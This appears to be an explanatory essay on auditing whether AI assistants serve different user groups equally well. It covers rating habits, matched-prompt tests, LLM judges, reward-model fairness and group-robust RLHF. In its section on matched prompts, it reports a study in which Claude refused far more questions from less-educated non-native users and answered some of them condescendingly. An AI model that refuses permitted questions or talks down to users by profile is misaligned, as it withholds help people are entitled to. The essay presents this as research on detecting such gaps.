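Medical tests can reveal illnesses that people don't report. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with their own diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. Underreporting across India doesn't establish that people in Bihar underreport more than people in Kerala, but it does confirm that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of good health.

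An assistant's users may be in the same position. If members of group B have never had good software in their own language, they may be impressed by an answer that members of group A would reject. Group B's ratings could then show no gap in service quality, or one that is much too small.

### Recorded waits and ratings of waits

By contrast, evidence from American clinics suggests that one group rates more harshly without being served worse. *The association between Asian patient race/ethnicity and lower satisfaction scores* (Liao, Chung and colleagues, 2020) analyzed about 247,000 surveys from two outpatient organizations in northern California. At the larger one, 82.4% of non-Hispanic white patients and 66.3% of Asian patients gave the top answer, "very good", when asked how likely they were to recommend their doctor. A gap of 11 points remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex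 and differences between doctors.

Liao and colleagues think differences in how people answer surveys explain this better than differences in care. Their strongest evidence concerns waiting, because clinics keep electronic records of it. *Clocks moving at different speeds*, a 2016 study, linked patients' surveys to those records. Asian patients gave their waits lower ratings than white patients did and reported longer waits. According to the records, no minority group was likely to wait longer.

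An earlier version of the study, *Do Clocks Move at Different Speeds?* (Chung, Johns and colleagues, 2015), found that waits differed among Asian subgroups. Across 213,375 responses, Chinese and Indian patients spent less time in the waiting room than white patients, while Japanese and Filipino patients spent more. All the Asian subgroups were still less satisfied after the researchers adjusted for the recorded wait, so longer waits don't explain the low ratings.

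Harsh scale use can't be the whole explanation either, because Asian patients also believed that they had waited longer. The researchers suggest that these patients had different expectations about waiting. The same could happen with an assistant's response time. If B's members rate its speed lower than A's do, the company can check its server logs to see whether they wait longer for answers.

The recorded waits can also serve as a rough reference point for comparing the two groups' ratings. At the larger organization that Liao and colleagues studied, white patients were 15 percentage points more likely than Asian patients to give the top rating for waiting time. On the other five questions they analyzed, the gap was 11 to 15 points. If Asian patients' expectations and use of the scale lower their ratings about as much on every question as on waiting time, worse care explains little of the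 gaps on the other five.

That is a large assumption, because patients may have firm expectations about waiting and none about how a nurse should greet them. Counting only "very good" answers also exaggerates the gap if Asian patients avoid the top of the scale, as they did in the vignette experiments. The surveys may not represent all patients either, since only 11.8% of Asian patients who received one returned it, compared with 22.7% of white patients.

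Waiting time is also a narrow measure of care, because a prompt doctor can still miss a diagnosis. Its advantage is that it is less likely than health outcomes to reflect how sick people were to begin with, as Oostrom (2017) points out in a study of waits at doctors' offices. Task completion has the same weakness as health outcomes, since B's members may complete fewer tasks because their tasks are harder. The evidence on Asian patients' treatment that Liao and colleagues cite is mixed. In one part of Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, Asian patients received mammograms and diabetes care at least as often as white patients. In another part, they were less likely to receive screening in several cities.

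Liao and colleagues warn that adjusting the scores would erase a meaningful difference if Asian patients do get worse care. But if their care is equally good and they rate it lower, unadjusted scores make doctors with many Asian patients look worse than they are. Doctors whose patients were more than 30% Asian scored about 3 points lower out of 100 on average, enough to drop from the 58th percentile nationally to the 18th. The researchers recommend looking at adjusted and unadjusted scores together.

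### Sending the same request from different users

Researchers can test an assistant more cleanly than a clinic because they can send it the same request as many times as they like. In a matched-prompt test, they keep the intent of the request fixed and vary only the user's language or stated profile, so harder tasks can't explain a difference in the quality of the answers. Harsh marking by users can't explain it either, because an answer key or a separate judge does the scoring.

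*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "quality-of-service harms" for differences in how useful a model is across social groups, and lists many tasks on which models do worse with non-standard dialects. *MIRA* (2026) applies matched testing to medicine, auditing whether models answer low-risk medical questions with comparable information when signals about the user vary.

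Two studies from 2024 show the main ways to run such a test, though developers have since replaced the models they used. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, varied the user's profile by putting a short biography before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions, all multiple choice. They compared the answers with those given without a biography. The wording of each question stayed the same, so a model couldn't do worse because it misread the user's English.

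GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered significantly fewer questions about misconceptions correctly when the user's biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker. On the science questions, the effect was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not significant for GPT-4. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When the researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of them.

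Ratings could easily miss this kind of gap. In one refusal, Claude told a user from a small village that the question seemed outside the user's experience. The user can't know that other people got the right answer to the same question, and may even appreciate the caution.

The biographies are the study's weak point. A language model wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but the design is more realistic for assistants that remember personal details from earlier conversations.

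In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) varied the language of prompts by having 124 native and non-native English speakers write them. Participants saw a task and the answer it should produce, then wrote the missing part of the prompt. The researchers sent the resulting 12,519 prompts to five models. Fixing the desired answer keeps the intent the same while letting people write naturally.

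On tasks with an objectively correct answer, three of the five models did significantly better for native speakers, but by about one percentage point or less. GPT-4o, for example, scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. All the writers had at least a high-school or university level of English, so the study could easily miss problems that affect people who know less English.

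The gap reversed on the one subjective task, which was to judge how favourable a food review was meant to be. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time for non-native speakers and 77% for native speakers, because it often read native speakers' reviews as more positive than they intended. Responses to non-native speakers also scored higher on writing tasks, but those scores measured how closely a response matched the model's response to the dataset's original prompt, and a different response can be just as good.

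When Reusens and colleagues truthfully told five models whether the writer was a native speaker, all five did significantly better for native speakers on the objective tasks. When they swapped the labels, only two still did significantly better for the actual native speakers. For some models, then, the label matters at least as much as the user's English. A model that misreads a dialect needs more training on it, but one that gives worse answers to people identified as non-native speakers has to stop using that information.

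*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares prompts written in a dialect with prompts that state an identity. It suggests that differences by dialect in how models handle safety come from particular training methods and aren't inherent to language models, since the Qwen model it tested behaved differently from the rest. However, the dialect features were inserted by software, which can produce sentences no speaker would write. If a model handles those sentences poorly, the test may overstate the gap for real speakers.

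The choice of questions can also exaggerate a gap. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models were on average less accurate on questions in non-standard English. The drop was larger among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. For Singaporean and African American English, it ranged from 5 to 16 points on a reading test and from 7 to 20 points on a broad knowledge test.

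Those larger figures would be above zero even if dialect made no difference to overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in each version, with 70 right in both, 10 right only in standard English and 10 right only in the dialect, so the real gap is zero. Among the 80 questions it got right in standard English, it gets only 70 right in the dialect, an apparent drop of 12.5 points. The drop appears because this selection leaves out the 10 questions the model got right only in the dialect. An analyst should report the difference over all the questions, and could also reword them within standard English to see how much accuracy changes from rewording alone.

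### FABLE and the quality of non-native English

The largest recent matched-prompt study asks which features of non-native English matter. For it, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built a dataset called FABLE from real requests for help with writing. A language model translated Chinese users' prompts into English at chosen levels of fluency, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), on five dimensions:

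- **Content:** how relevant and developed the ideas are.
- **Organization:** whether they come in a logical order.
- **Vocabulary:** the range and choice of words.
- **Language use:** grammar and sentence construction.
- **Mechanics:** spelling, punctuation and formatting.

After quality checks, FABLE contained 190,911 prompt variants. Zhou and colleagues gave the same random sample of 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models and had another language model score each response from 1 to 5. They then used a regression to estimate how response quality changed with each dimension of fluency, controlling for model size, model family, prompt length and response length. They left out organization because it overlapped so much with the other dimensions that they could not isolate its effect.

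For each of the other four dimensions, a prompt that was one step more fluent got a response between 0.04 and 0.14 points better. Content and mechanics had the largest effects. Together, the four effects add up to between 0.26 and 0.46 points per step. If they are linear, a prompt at the lowest level on all four dimensions would get a response 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a prompt at the highest level. For comparison, a model ten times larger gave responses only about 0.21 points better.

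The models rarely copied users' spelling and grammar mistakes. But in a separate analysis of three models, prompts with weaker content, organization or vocabulary got responses that were weaker in the same respects. This is bad for someone who wants a more fluent email than they could write themselves. They may also struggle to notice the problem, so they could still rate the response highly.

The main regression mostly compares different requests, although its design suggests closer matching. FABLE has at most 14 versions of each original prompt, so in a random sample of 5,000 variants, roughly 70% or more would be the only version of their request in the sample. People who wrote thin, vague prompts in Chinese may have wanted things that are harder to do well. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings on three models. More fluent content,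 vocabulary and mechanics still went with better responses, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones.

Making a prompt less fluent can also remove information from it. The judge saw a good translation of the original request, while the model saw only the variant. If the variant left out a word limit, the judge would penalize a response for ignoring a limit the model never saw. Human raters gave 100 of the variants an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so this probably happened sometimes but not often. On the other hand, controlling for response length could hide part of the gap, because if less fluent users get shorter, less useful responses, the regression removes the effect of length.

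### What the judge's accuracy permits

To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues had two people score 100 responses. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the average of the two people's scores. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 means that the judge and the people would agree on which of two random responses is better roughly 69% of the time.

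The judge is too inaccurate to tell whether a particular user got a bad response. It can be accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of responses, because random errors mostly cancel, but only if its errors are unrelated to the fluency of the prompt. The models partly mirror users' vocabulary, so a judge that scores rich vocabulary higher would underrate equally useful but plainer responses to less fluent users, and FABLE would overstate the gap.

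A sample of 100 responses can't rule this out. Suppose half of them answered fluent prompts and half answered less fluent ones, and that the differences between the judge's scores and people's have a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimate of how much the judge favours responses to fluent prompts would have a standard error of 0.2 points, larger than any of the four effects. Detecting a bias of 0.1 points reliably would take about 1,600 human-scored responses of each kind. That is a lot of work, but a company that bases decisions on an automatic judge should have people score at least some responses for each user group.

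### Telling scorer error from a real difference

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reward models for scorer error. The study used 2,000 titles and abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science, and treated the disciplines as user groups. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response was the paper's actual abstract. In every reward model, average scores differed significantly between disciplines in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs.

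Song and colleagues call this unfairness. Their definition of fairness requires equal average rewards when the responses are equally good, and they assume these responses are equally good because experts wrote all of them. But they deliberately used prompts that weren't equivalent across the disciplines, because real user groups ask different questions. Mathematicians may write terse abstracts that only name a theorem, while economists may explain why their result matters. If a reward model scores the economists' abstracts higher, it may be underrating the mathematics, or the economists' abstracts may really be more informative.

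Even if service quality were equal, average scores could still differ between groups, because reward models trained on choices have no common zero across prompts. The arbitrary zero also undermines the finding that better reward models are fairer. To compare models, Song and colleagues divided the largest difference between disciplines by each model's average score. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes this percentage without changing any of its choices. The percentages ranged from about 10% to 263%, and one was negative.

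The share of the variation in scores that discipline explains doesn't depend on the scores' zero point or unit. Calculated from the published test statistics, this share ranges from 3% to 18% across models. The two models ranked highest on a leaderboard of reward models have shares of 16% and 3%, so a high rank doesn't reliably mean small differences between disciplines.

Most of the reward models ranked the disciplines in much the same way. For five of the seven others, average scores by discipline correlated above 0.8 with those of the top-ranked model. The researchers suspect a bias from similar training data, but real differences between the abstracts would produce the same agreement.

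Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids these problems. A researcher could pair each abstract with a copy that contains an error, such as a conclusion that contradicts the results, and count how often the reward model prefers the original. If it does so for 95% of the physics pairs and 80% of the economics pairs, and the errors are equally obvious to experts, the reward model makes more scoring errors in economics. Yang's experiment was similarly controlled, changing only the dialect of a problem.

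Translation offers a similar check for judges that work in several languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) had a language model judge answers to the same questions in six languages, and those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To test whether the judge was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher.

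This is good evidence that the Hindi answers really were worse. The researchers also conclude that the language of an answer doesn't affect the judge's score, but that doesn't follow from the evidence. In the invented scores below, the judge takes off 0.3 points for Hindi, and the translated answers still come out in the same order.

| | Judged in English | Judged in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first written in English | 4.5 | 4.2 |
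| Answer first written in Hindi | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Here the original answers differ by 1.1 points, of which 0.8 comes from quality and 0.3 from scorer error. To separate the two, an analyst has to compare scores for the same answer in both languages, and should check that the translator hasn't made it better or worse.

### Usage logs and the Bing audit

Matched prompts are artificial, so a company will also want to examine usage logs, which record what real users do after they get an answer. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) used such logs to check whether Microsoft's search engine Bing served men and women, and people of different ages, equally well. The data covered 32 million impressions (single views of a results page) from 4 million users over two weeks in 2016.

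One study of search users measured satisfaction in four ways: how often people rephrased a search, how many results they clicked, how many clicks led to a visit of more than 30 seconds, and a combined score called graded utility. Men and women hardly differed, but older users did better than younger ones on all four measures. On a normalized scale from 0 to 1, the number of long visits was 0 for users under 18 and 0.31 for those aged 55 to 74.

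Behaviour can mislead, as ratings can. Someone who reads slowly may spend 30 seconds on a useless page, which would count as a success. Groups also search for different things. In these data, 30% of older users' searches were for a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users', and such searches are usually easy to satisfy. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore tried three ways of separating satisfaction from other differences between the groups.

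**Context matching** compares people in nearly identical situations. The researchers kept only searches for a particular website that every group had made at least ten times. For each search, they found the result on which most users ended with a long visit. They kept only impressions that ended on that result and had the same first eight results. This left 1.2 million impressions from 19,000 distinct searches. The differences between age groups became much smaller, so the researchers concluded that the large raw differences were unlikely to reflect real differences in satisfaction.

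The matching also excludes many of the ways a service can fail people. If Bing gave younger users worse results for the same search, the requirement of identical pages would exclude those cases. People who gave up without finding anything are missing too, because the researchers kept only successful searches. So the analysis mainly shows that different age groups behave similarly when an easy search works.

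The same approach would work much worse for an assistant. Suppose 80% of group A's members and 60% of group B's get a correct answer to the same question. An analyst who compared only people who got identical answers would find no difference, because the groups differ in how often they get the correct answer.

**The multilevel model** covers a wider range of searches. The researchers fitted it to a random sample of 1.4 million impressions. For each combination of age group, gender and topic, it estimates a starting level of each sign of satisfaction and how fast that level falls as searches get harder. These estimates combine separate effects for age, gender and topic, so data from large groups helps stabilize the estimates for small ones. Older users still did slightly better at the same estimated difficulty, especially on hard searches. The model doesn't account for the possibility that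 two people who typed the same words wanted different things.

Mehrotra and colleagues estimated difficulty by ranking the searches within each group by graded utility and averaging each search's percentile across the groups. A search at the 30th percentile for younger users and the 34th for older users would be at the 32nd overall. This is a sound use of within-group scaling. If they had used raw utility, searches made mostly by a poorly served group would have looked difficult because of the poor service, and adjusting for difficulty would have hidden the gap. They left the outcomes raw, so the groups could still differ, whereas per-group standardization of reward rescales the outcome itself.

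However, if nearly all of one group's searches are hard, ranking them within the group still places half of them below the group's median difficulty. The model's estimate of the group's effect may then include the effect of harder searches.

**Pairwise comparison** looks directly for differences in satisfaction between two people who made the same search. The researchers drew 2.7 billion pairs of impressions from about 62,000 searches. They counted whichever person rephrased the search more as less satisfied. If neither did, they looked for a difference in graded utility or in the number of long visits, using thresholds of 2.5 times the largest age or gender effect in the multilevel model to exclude ordinary differences in behaviour. Older users again appeared slightly more satisfied, but the estimated probability that one age group was more satisfied than another was always between 0.44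 and 0.56, where 0.5 means no difference.

The rule about rephrasing has no such threshold, which matters if groups differ in persistence. Someone who expects a good answer may rephrase a failed question three times, while someone with low expectations may give up after one attempt. Under this rule, the person who gave up would count as more satisfied.

Mehrotra and colleagues thought the small remaining age difference was a real pattern in the data, but they did not attribute it to satisfaction. When they applied the pairwise method to 1.2 million pairs from a competing search engine, using only the number of clicks, older users again scored slightly higher. Because the two companies had built their engines independently, the researchers thought unmeasured differences between age groups were the more likely cause.

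Their caution is reasonable, but the second engine provides only weak evidence. Users aged 35 and over made up about 86% of the people in the Bing data. A company that improves its search engine by looking at average satisfaction will mostly improve it for that group, and a competitor that does the same will end up with the same gap.

A company auditing an assistant's logs can keep the useful part of this design by matching people on what they asked but not on the answers they received. It should include conversations that ended in failure and have experts or automatic tests score a sample of the answers. If members of group B ask the same questions as members of group A but get fewer correct answers, the company has found a service-quality gap, even if both groups click, return and rate the assistant in the same way.

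## Deciding what to standardize, what to report and what to repair

A team that has run these checks knows how both groups rate the same answers, how often the answers are correct, and whether the scorer treats the groups alike. It must then decide whether to correct the ratings, the scorer or the assistant.

### From findings to action

If a reward model or a judge produced the rewards, the team should test it first, because its errors would affect every later comparison. The team should then check scale use and correctness, and estimate the attainable ceiling last, because that estimate requires ratings or scores the team already trusts.

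| Findings | Likely reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| B's members and experts like the answers, but the reward model scores them low or prefers flawed versions | Scorer error | Repair the scorer and rescore the answers before training |
| B's members rate shared answers lower than A's members do, by about the size of the raw gap; correctness is equal | Harsher scale use | Correct B's average in reports; leave the assistant alone |
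| Both groups rate shared answers alike; B's own answers contain more errors | Worse answers | Improve the assistant for B |
| Both groups' ratings are equal; B's answers contain more errors | Worse answers, hidden by generous ratings or by faults that users can't see | Treat it as a service gap and rely on correctness |
| B's answers are correct, but B's members prefer correct answers in another style | Unmet preference | Collect B's preferences and train on them |
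| Expert-written answers and the best of many samples also score low with B | Lower attainable ceiling | Look for missing data or tools; repeat the estimate with each new model |
| Shared answers explain part of the gap and errors explain another part | Mixture | Estimate each part and start with the largest one that better answers could close |
| Two anchors give different corrections | Unresolved | Report both results and find out why they differ |

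"Equal" in this table has to mean more than "not significantly different". If experts mark 200 answers per group and find 90% correct in both, the margin of error for the difference is still about 6 percentage points.

### Estimating the attainable ceiling

One way to estimate B's ceiling is to have experts answer a random sample of B's real questions. B's members then rate these answers mixed in with the assistant's, without knowing who wrote which. The experts need to know B's language and purposes, or they may write what A's members would like. The assistant may beat the experts on some questions, so the experts' average rating is achievable but may be below the ceiling.

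The other way is to have the assistant answer each question many times and keep the highest-rated answer. Suppose B's average rating is 0.30, and ratings of different answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.56. That figure is too optimistic because the top answer wins partly through a lucky rating. If real quality has a standard deviation of 0.12 and random rating error has one of 0.09, new raters would give the winning answers only 0.47 on average. The team should report 0.47.

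The estimate also rises with the number of samples. It would be 0.40 with four answers per question instead of 16, so the groups are comparable only if the team uses the same number for both. If there is any doubt about the reward model, people should choose the best answers, because a model that misjudges B's answers will pick the wrong ones and make B's ceiling look low.

The two estimates are most useful together. If B's members rate the expert-written answers 0.65, the assistant could gain 0.17 by more often giving the kind of answer it can already write. The remaining 0.18 would probably require new training data or tools.

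A group's measured ceiling can be low because the group supplied little of the training data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) simulated a minority that wanted film reviews to be positive and short, and varied its share of the data. A model trained with an existing method for protecting the worst-off group averaged 0.673 on the minority's reward when the minority supplied 20% of the data, and 0.590 when it supplied 1%. A model trained on the true rewards reached 0.808. The minority's preferences never changed, but an analyst who estimated the ceiling only from the models trained with the existing method would have concluded that a smaller minority is harder to please.

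The definition of "feasible" can hide neglect in the same way. Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's result with the best mix of answers within a set distance of a reference model. If that distance is zero, only the reference model is feasible, so every group is at its ceiling by definition, however badly the reference model serves it. They also show how to split the shortfall from what each member would like best into two parts, one due to disagreement within the group and the other due to staying near the reference model. If the second part is large, that is a reason to improve the reference model.

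A team that sets priorities by how far each group is from its ceiling can make a group's neglect permanent. If group B's ceiling looks low, its shortfall looks small, so the team puts little effort into B and the ceiling stays low. Recording how much training data and testing each group has received helps prevent this. If B supplied 2% of the preference data, a low ceiling is poor evidence that its wishes are hard to meet.

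### What each training option assumes

Training options differ in whether they need the groups' rewards to have a common zero, a common unit or both.

| Option | Common zero needed? | Common unit needed? | How it can fail a badly served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-group standardization | No | No, if each group's spread reflects only scale use | Erratic answers widen the spread and reduce the group's weight |
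| Centring on the group's mean without dividing | No | Yes | A group that uses little of the scale gets little weight |
| One global baseline | No | Yes | As with centring, but with noisier updates |
| Separate quality and preference tracks | No | Depends on how developers scale each track | The quality score can miss what the group needs most |
| Distance from the attainable ceiling | No | Yes | Past neglect lowers the ceiling and the apparent shortfall |
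| Maximizing the lowest group reward | Yes | Yes | Training may protect the wrong group |
| Minimizing the highest group loss | No | No, but groups must choose equally consistently | A group with inconsistent choices can take weight from a badly served one |

Shared answers can show whether dividing by a group's standard deviation is justified. In the running example, both groups rated the correct answers 0.40 higher than the flawed ones, so their ratings already share a unit and centring is enough. Dividing by each group's standard deviation as well would needlessly give B's rewards half the weight of A's. If B's ratings of the shared answers had been twice as spread out as A's, the team could have divided by the spread on those answers, which doesn't depend on how erratic B's own service is.

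A global baseline doesn't require groups' rewards to share a zero point, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update. Wang and colleagues note that P-GRPO with a single cluster uses a global baseline and is equivalent to the existing algorithm REINFORCE++. Subtracting each group's ceiling doesn't change the expected update either. A group's distance from its ceiling matters when a team uses it to decide which groups get more weight, data or staff.

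Developers who use separate tracks, as in PARPO, still have to choose how much weight to give soundness relative to personal fit. The quality track is easiest to compare across groups if it uses a reward with a fixed zero, such as one for passing a test.

Making the groups' reward distributions more alike is not a safe goal by itself, because per-group standardization does this without improving any answers. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) aims for similar distributions across types of training data, such as helpfulness and harmlessness data, although it calls absolute rewards across types "generally incomparable".

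### Objectives that protect the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that, unlike the first five options, gives priority to a group because it is badly served. The method sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeating until the groups stop changing. During training, it then finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

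In the main test, GPT-4 played users with different preferences and compared the trained models' answers with those of Tulu2-7B, the starting model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers when playing users from the second group in each pair. That group was the minority in the 10-to-1 mix.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, even mix of users | One reward model, 10-to-1 mix |
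|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The MaxMin model appears to have learned from an even mix of users, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Its advantage there is 2 to 8 percentage points, but the test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Balancing the data accounts for much of the improvement over the last column.

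The method may also protect the wrong group, because it compares average rewards from separately trained reward models, each with an arbitrary zero point. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by measuring regret, which is how far a model falls short of the best model for each group, but their algorithm uses the reward level. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that when the reward model is uncertain, training should guard against the largest plausible regret rather than the lowest plausible reward.

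*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction errors instead of reward levels. (Its method is abbreviated GRPO, but it is unrelated to the algorithm of the same name that standardizes rewards within batches of completions.) The language model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss for a group is high when it fails to favour the answers the group preferred. The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises it as the group's losses accumulate, and uses it to scale the updates from that group's data.

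Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions about politics, religion and other subjects, with data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most common answer as preferred and a random other option as rejected. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the loss of the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries by giving more weight to two countries on which the model had initially done badly. The test measured how well the model predicted a country's most popular opinion, so we learn little from it about people there who disagree with that opinion. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance, and that the method offers little when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

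Losses are also hard to compare between groups. Suppose A's members choose the better of two answers 88% of the time and B's members 73%, because B's choices are less consistent. Even a model that predicts both groups' choice probabilities perfectly will have an average loss of 0.37 for A and 0.58 for B. If a team weights groups by their loss, B will keep getting extra weight even though the model has nothing left to learn about it. The team can reduce this problem by estimating each group's lowest possible loss and weighting groups by how far their actual loss exceeds it.

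*MPO* (2025) later criticized MaxMin-RLHF for unstable training and for the effort of fitting several reward models. Mukherjee and colleagues showed that it also does badly when the worst-off group is a small minority, because that group's reward model has too little data. Their alternative uses everyone's data to learn traits that all groups share, and each group's own data to learn how much that group values each trait. In the film-review test, this raised the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687 when the minority supplied 1% of the data. In a second test, on school mathematics, the minority wanted long explanations in the form of guiding questions. The new method did better when the minority supplied up to 10% of the data, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. Pooling data seems to help most when a group has very little of its own.

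Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a proof that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose reward model distinguishes least between answers. This can hold only if some convention fixes the zero point of the rewards. When it holds, the "worst-off" group may be one whose members have mild or inconsistent preferences rather than one that gets bad answers.

Rules that protect the worst-off also reward exaggeration. In an example from Park and colleagues, one rater gives the first of two answers 60% support and everyone else gives it 20%. The rule takes the lowest support each answer receives and rescales the results to sum to one, so the first answer gets a third. If the lone rater claims 87% support instead, the first answer gets about 60%, which is what that rater wanted. Before training with such a rule, a team should use outcomes that don't depend on ratings to confirm that the group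 it protects is badly served.

### The dispute over adjusting scores by group

One argument for adjustment is that raw scores can penalize doctors for who their patients are. In the Californian data that Liao and colleagues analyzed, doctors with more Asian patients had lower average scores. Neither white nor Asian patients' ratings changed significantly with the share of Asian patients, so the lower averages came from the mix of raters. In 2013, satisfaction scores determined about 2% of primary care doctors' pay and 1% of specialists'. Without adjustment, a doctor could gain by seeing fewer Asian patients. A company that judged product teams by raw ratings would similarly give them a reason to avoid users who rate harshly.

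Opponents can reply that the same pattern would appear if every doctor gave Asian patients slightly worse care. Each group's ratings would still be flat across doctors, and the overall average would still fall as the share of Asian patients rose. The more consistent the worse care is across doctors, the harder it is to distinguish from a trait of the group. If it were the same for every doctor, subtracting the groups' average difference would remove the disparity from the ratings completely.

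American patient surveys adjust for some characteristics but not for race. According to Liao and colleagues, the consortium behind the CAHPS surveys recommends adjusting for general health, age and education. A Medicare version has also adjusted for mental health, low income, use of a Chinese questionnaire, and whether someone helped the patient answer or answered for them. The usual reason for leaving out race is that adjusting for it could hide unequal treatment, which these surveys should be able to reveal. The same objection applies to education, since less educated patients may get worse care too. The statistics are the same in both cases, so treating race differently depends on a judgement about which mistake would be worse. Adjusting for the language of the questionnaire comes close to adjusting for ethnicity, but it is easier to defend because language is a plausible cause of different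 answers.

The second precedent comes from employment testing in the 1980s, when the US Employment Service converted job applicants' scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and all others. State job offices used the percentiles to decide whom to refer to employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

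Both sides of that dispute had a sound statistical point. Suppose test scores and job performance each have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and a correlation of 0.3, and the second group averages 1 point lower on the test but only 0.3 lower in performance. Take one person from each group, both of whom would perform one standard deviation above the first group's average. If the cut-off is the first group's average test score, the person from the first group passes 62% of the time and the person from the second 26%. A cut-off on raw scores therefore excludes good workers from the second group far more often. This was the argument for conversion.

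But in the same example, people with equal raw scores have equal expected performance, whatever their group. Conversion would treat a score of 0 in the second group like a score of 1 in the first, although the person who scored 0 has an expected performance 0.3 lower. Opponents could fairly say that conversion ranked individuals by race when their raw scores already gave the best available prediction.

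The law covers employment tests, not rewards for AI training. Converting test scores improved the chances of applicants from the lower-scoring group, but applying the same calculation to B's ratings does not by itself help B's members, and it can hide the fact that they receive worse service.

A team can meet both sides' concerns by correcting for a measured rating habit rather than for group membership. If B's members rate the same answers 0.20 lower, the team has grounds to correct for 0.20 of the 0.50 gap, but not for all of it. If the team also publishes the raw figures, readers who distrust the correction can undo it.

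### A finished report on groups A and B

Suppose the company has collected ratings from 400 people per group for each kind of answer, with different people rating each kind, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25. Experts have also marked 400 answers per group to matched questions.

| Measure | A | B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean rating of own answers | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 (0.47 to 0.53) |
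| Mean rating of shared answers | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) |
| Gap corrected for scale use | – | – | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) |
| Mean rating of expert-written answers | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Shortfall from expert-written answers | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.23 (0.18 to 0.28) |
| Correct answers to matched questions | 90% | 70% | 20 points (15 to 25) |

The report should state the three assumptions behind the corrected gap: that people rate shared answers by the same standard as answers to their own questions, that the shared answers serve both groups equally well, and that B's harshness lowers every rating by about the same number of points. The company has checked the third assumption at two levels of quality.

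The company should then repeat the analysis with a different anchor. Suppose that when server logs record equal waits, B's members rate the assistant's speed 0.10 lower than A's members do. If that difference reflects harshness alone, the corrected gap is 0.40, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.45. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.30 and 0.40. The shared answers may have been harder for B's members to read, or B's members may rate speed more leniently than content. Until the company knows the cause, it should report both figures.

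The expert-written answers show how much this disagreement matters. With either anchor, the raw gap of 0.50 has three parts.

| Anchor | Scale use | Lower ceiling | Extra shortfall in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared answers | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Response times | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Changing the anchor moves 0.10 between scale use and the ceiling but doesn't change the shortfall in the last column, because a constant habit of harsh rating cancels out there. The company can therefore decide to improve B's answers before it knows how harshly B rates. That decision still depends on the experts having served both groups equally well and on the two groups' ratings sharing a common unit.

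A summary for managers might read as follows:

> Group B rates the assistant 0.50 lower than group A does. Harsher rating probably explains 0.10 to 0.20 of this. The answers B receives are also correct less often and fall further short of what experts can write. We will improve B's answers first, starting with the questions the assistant already sometimes answers well. We will not divide rewards by each group's spread during training.

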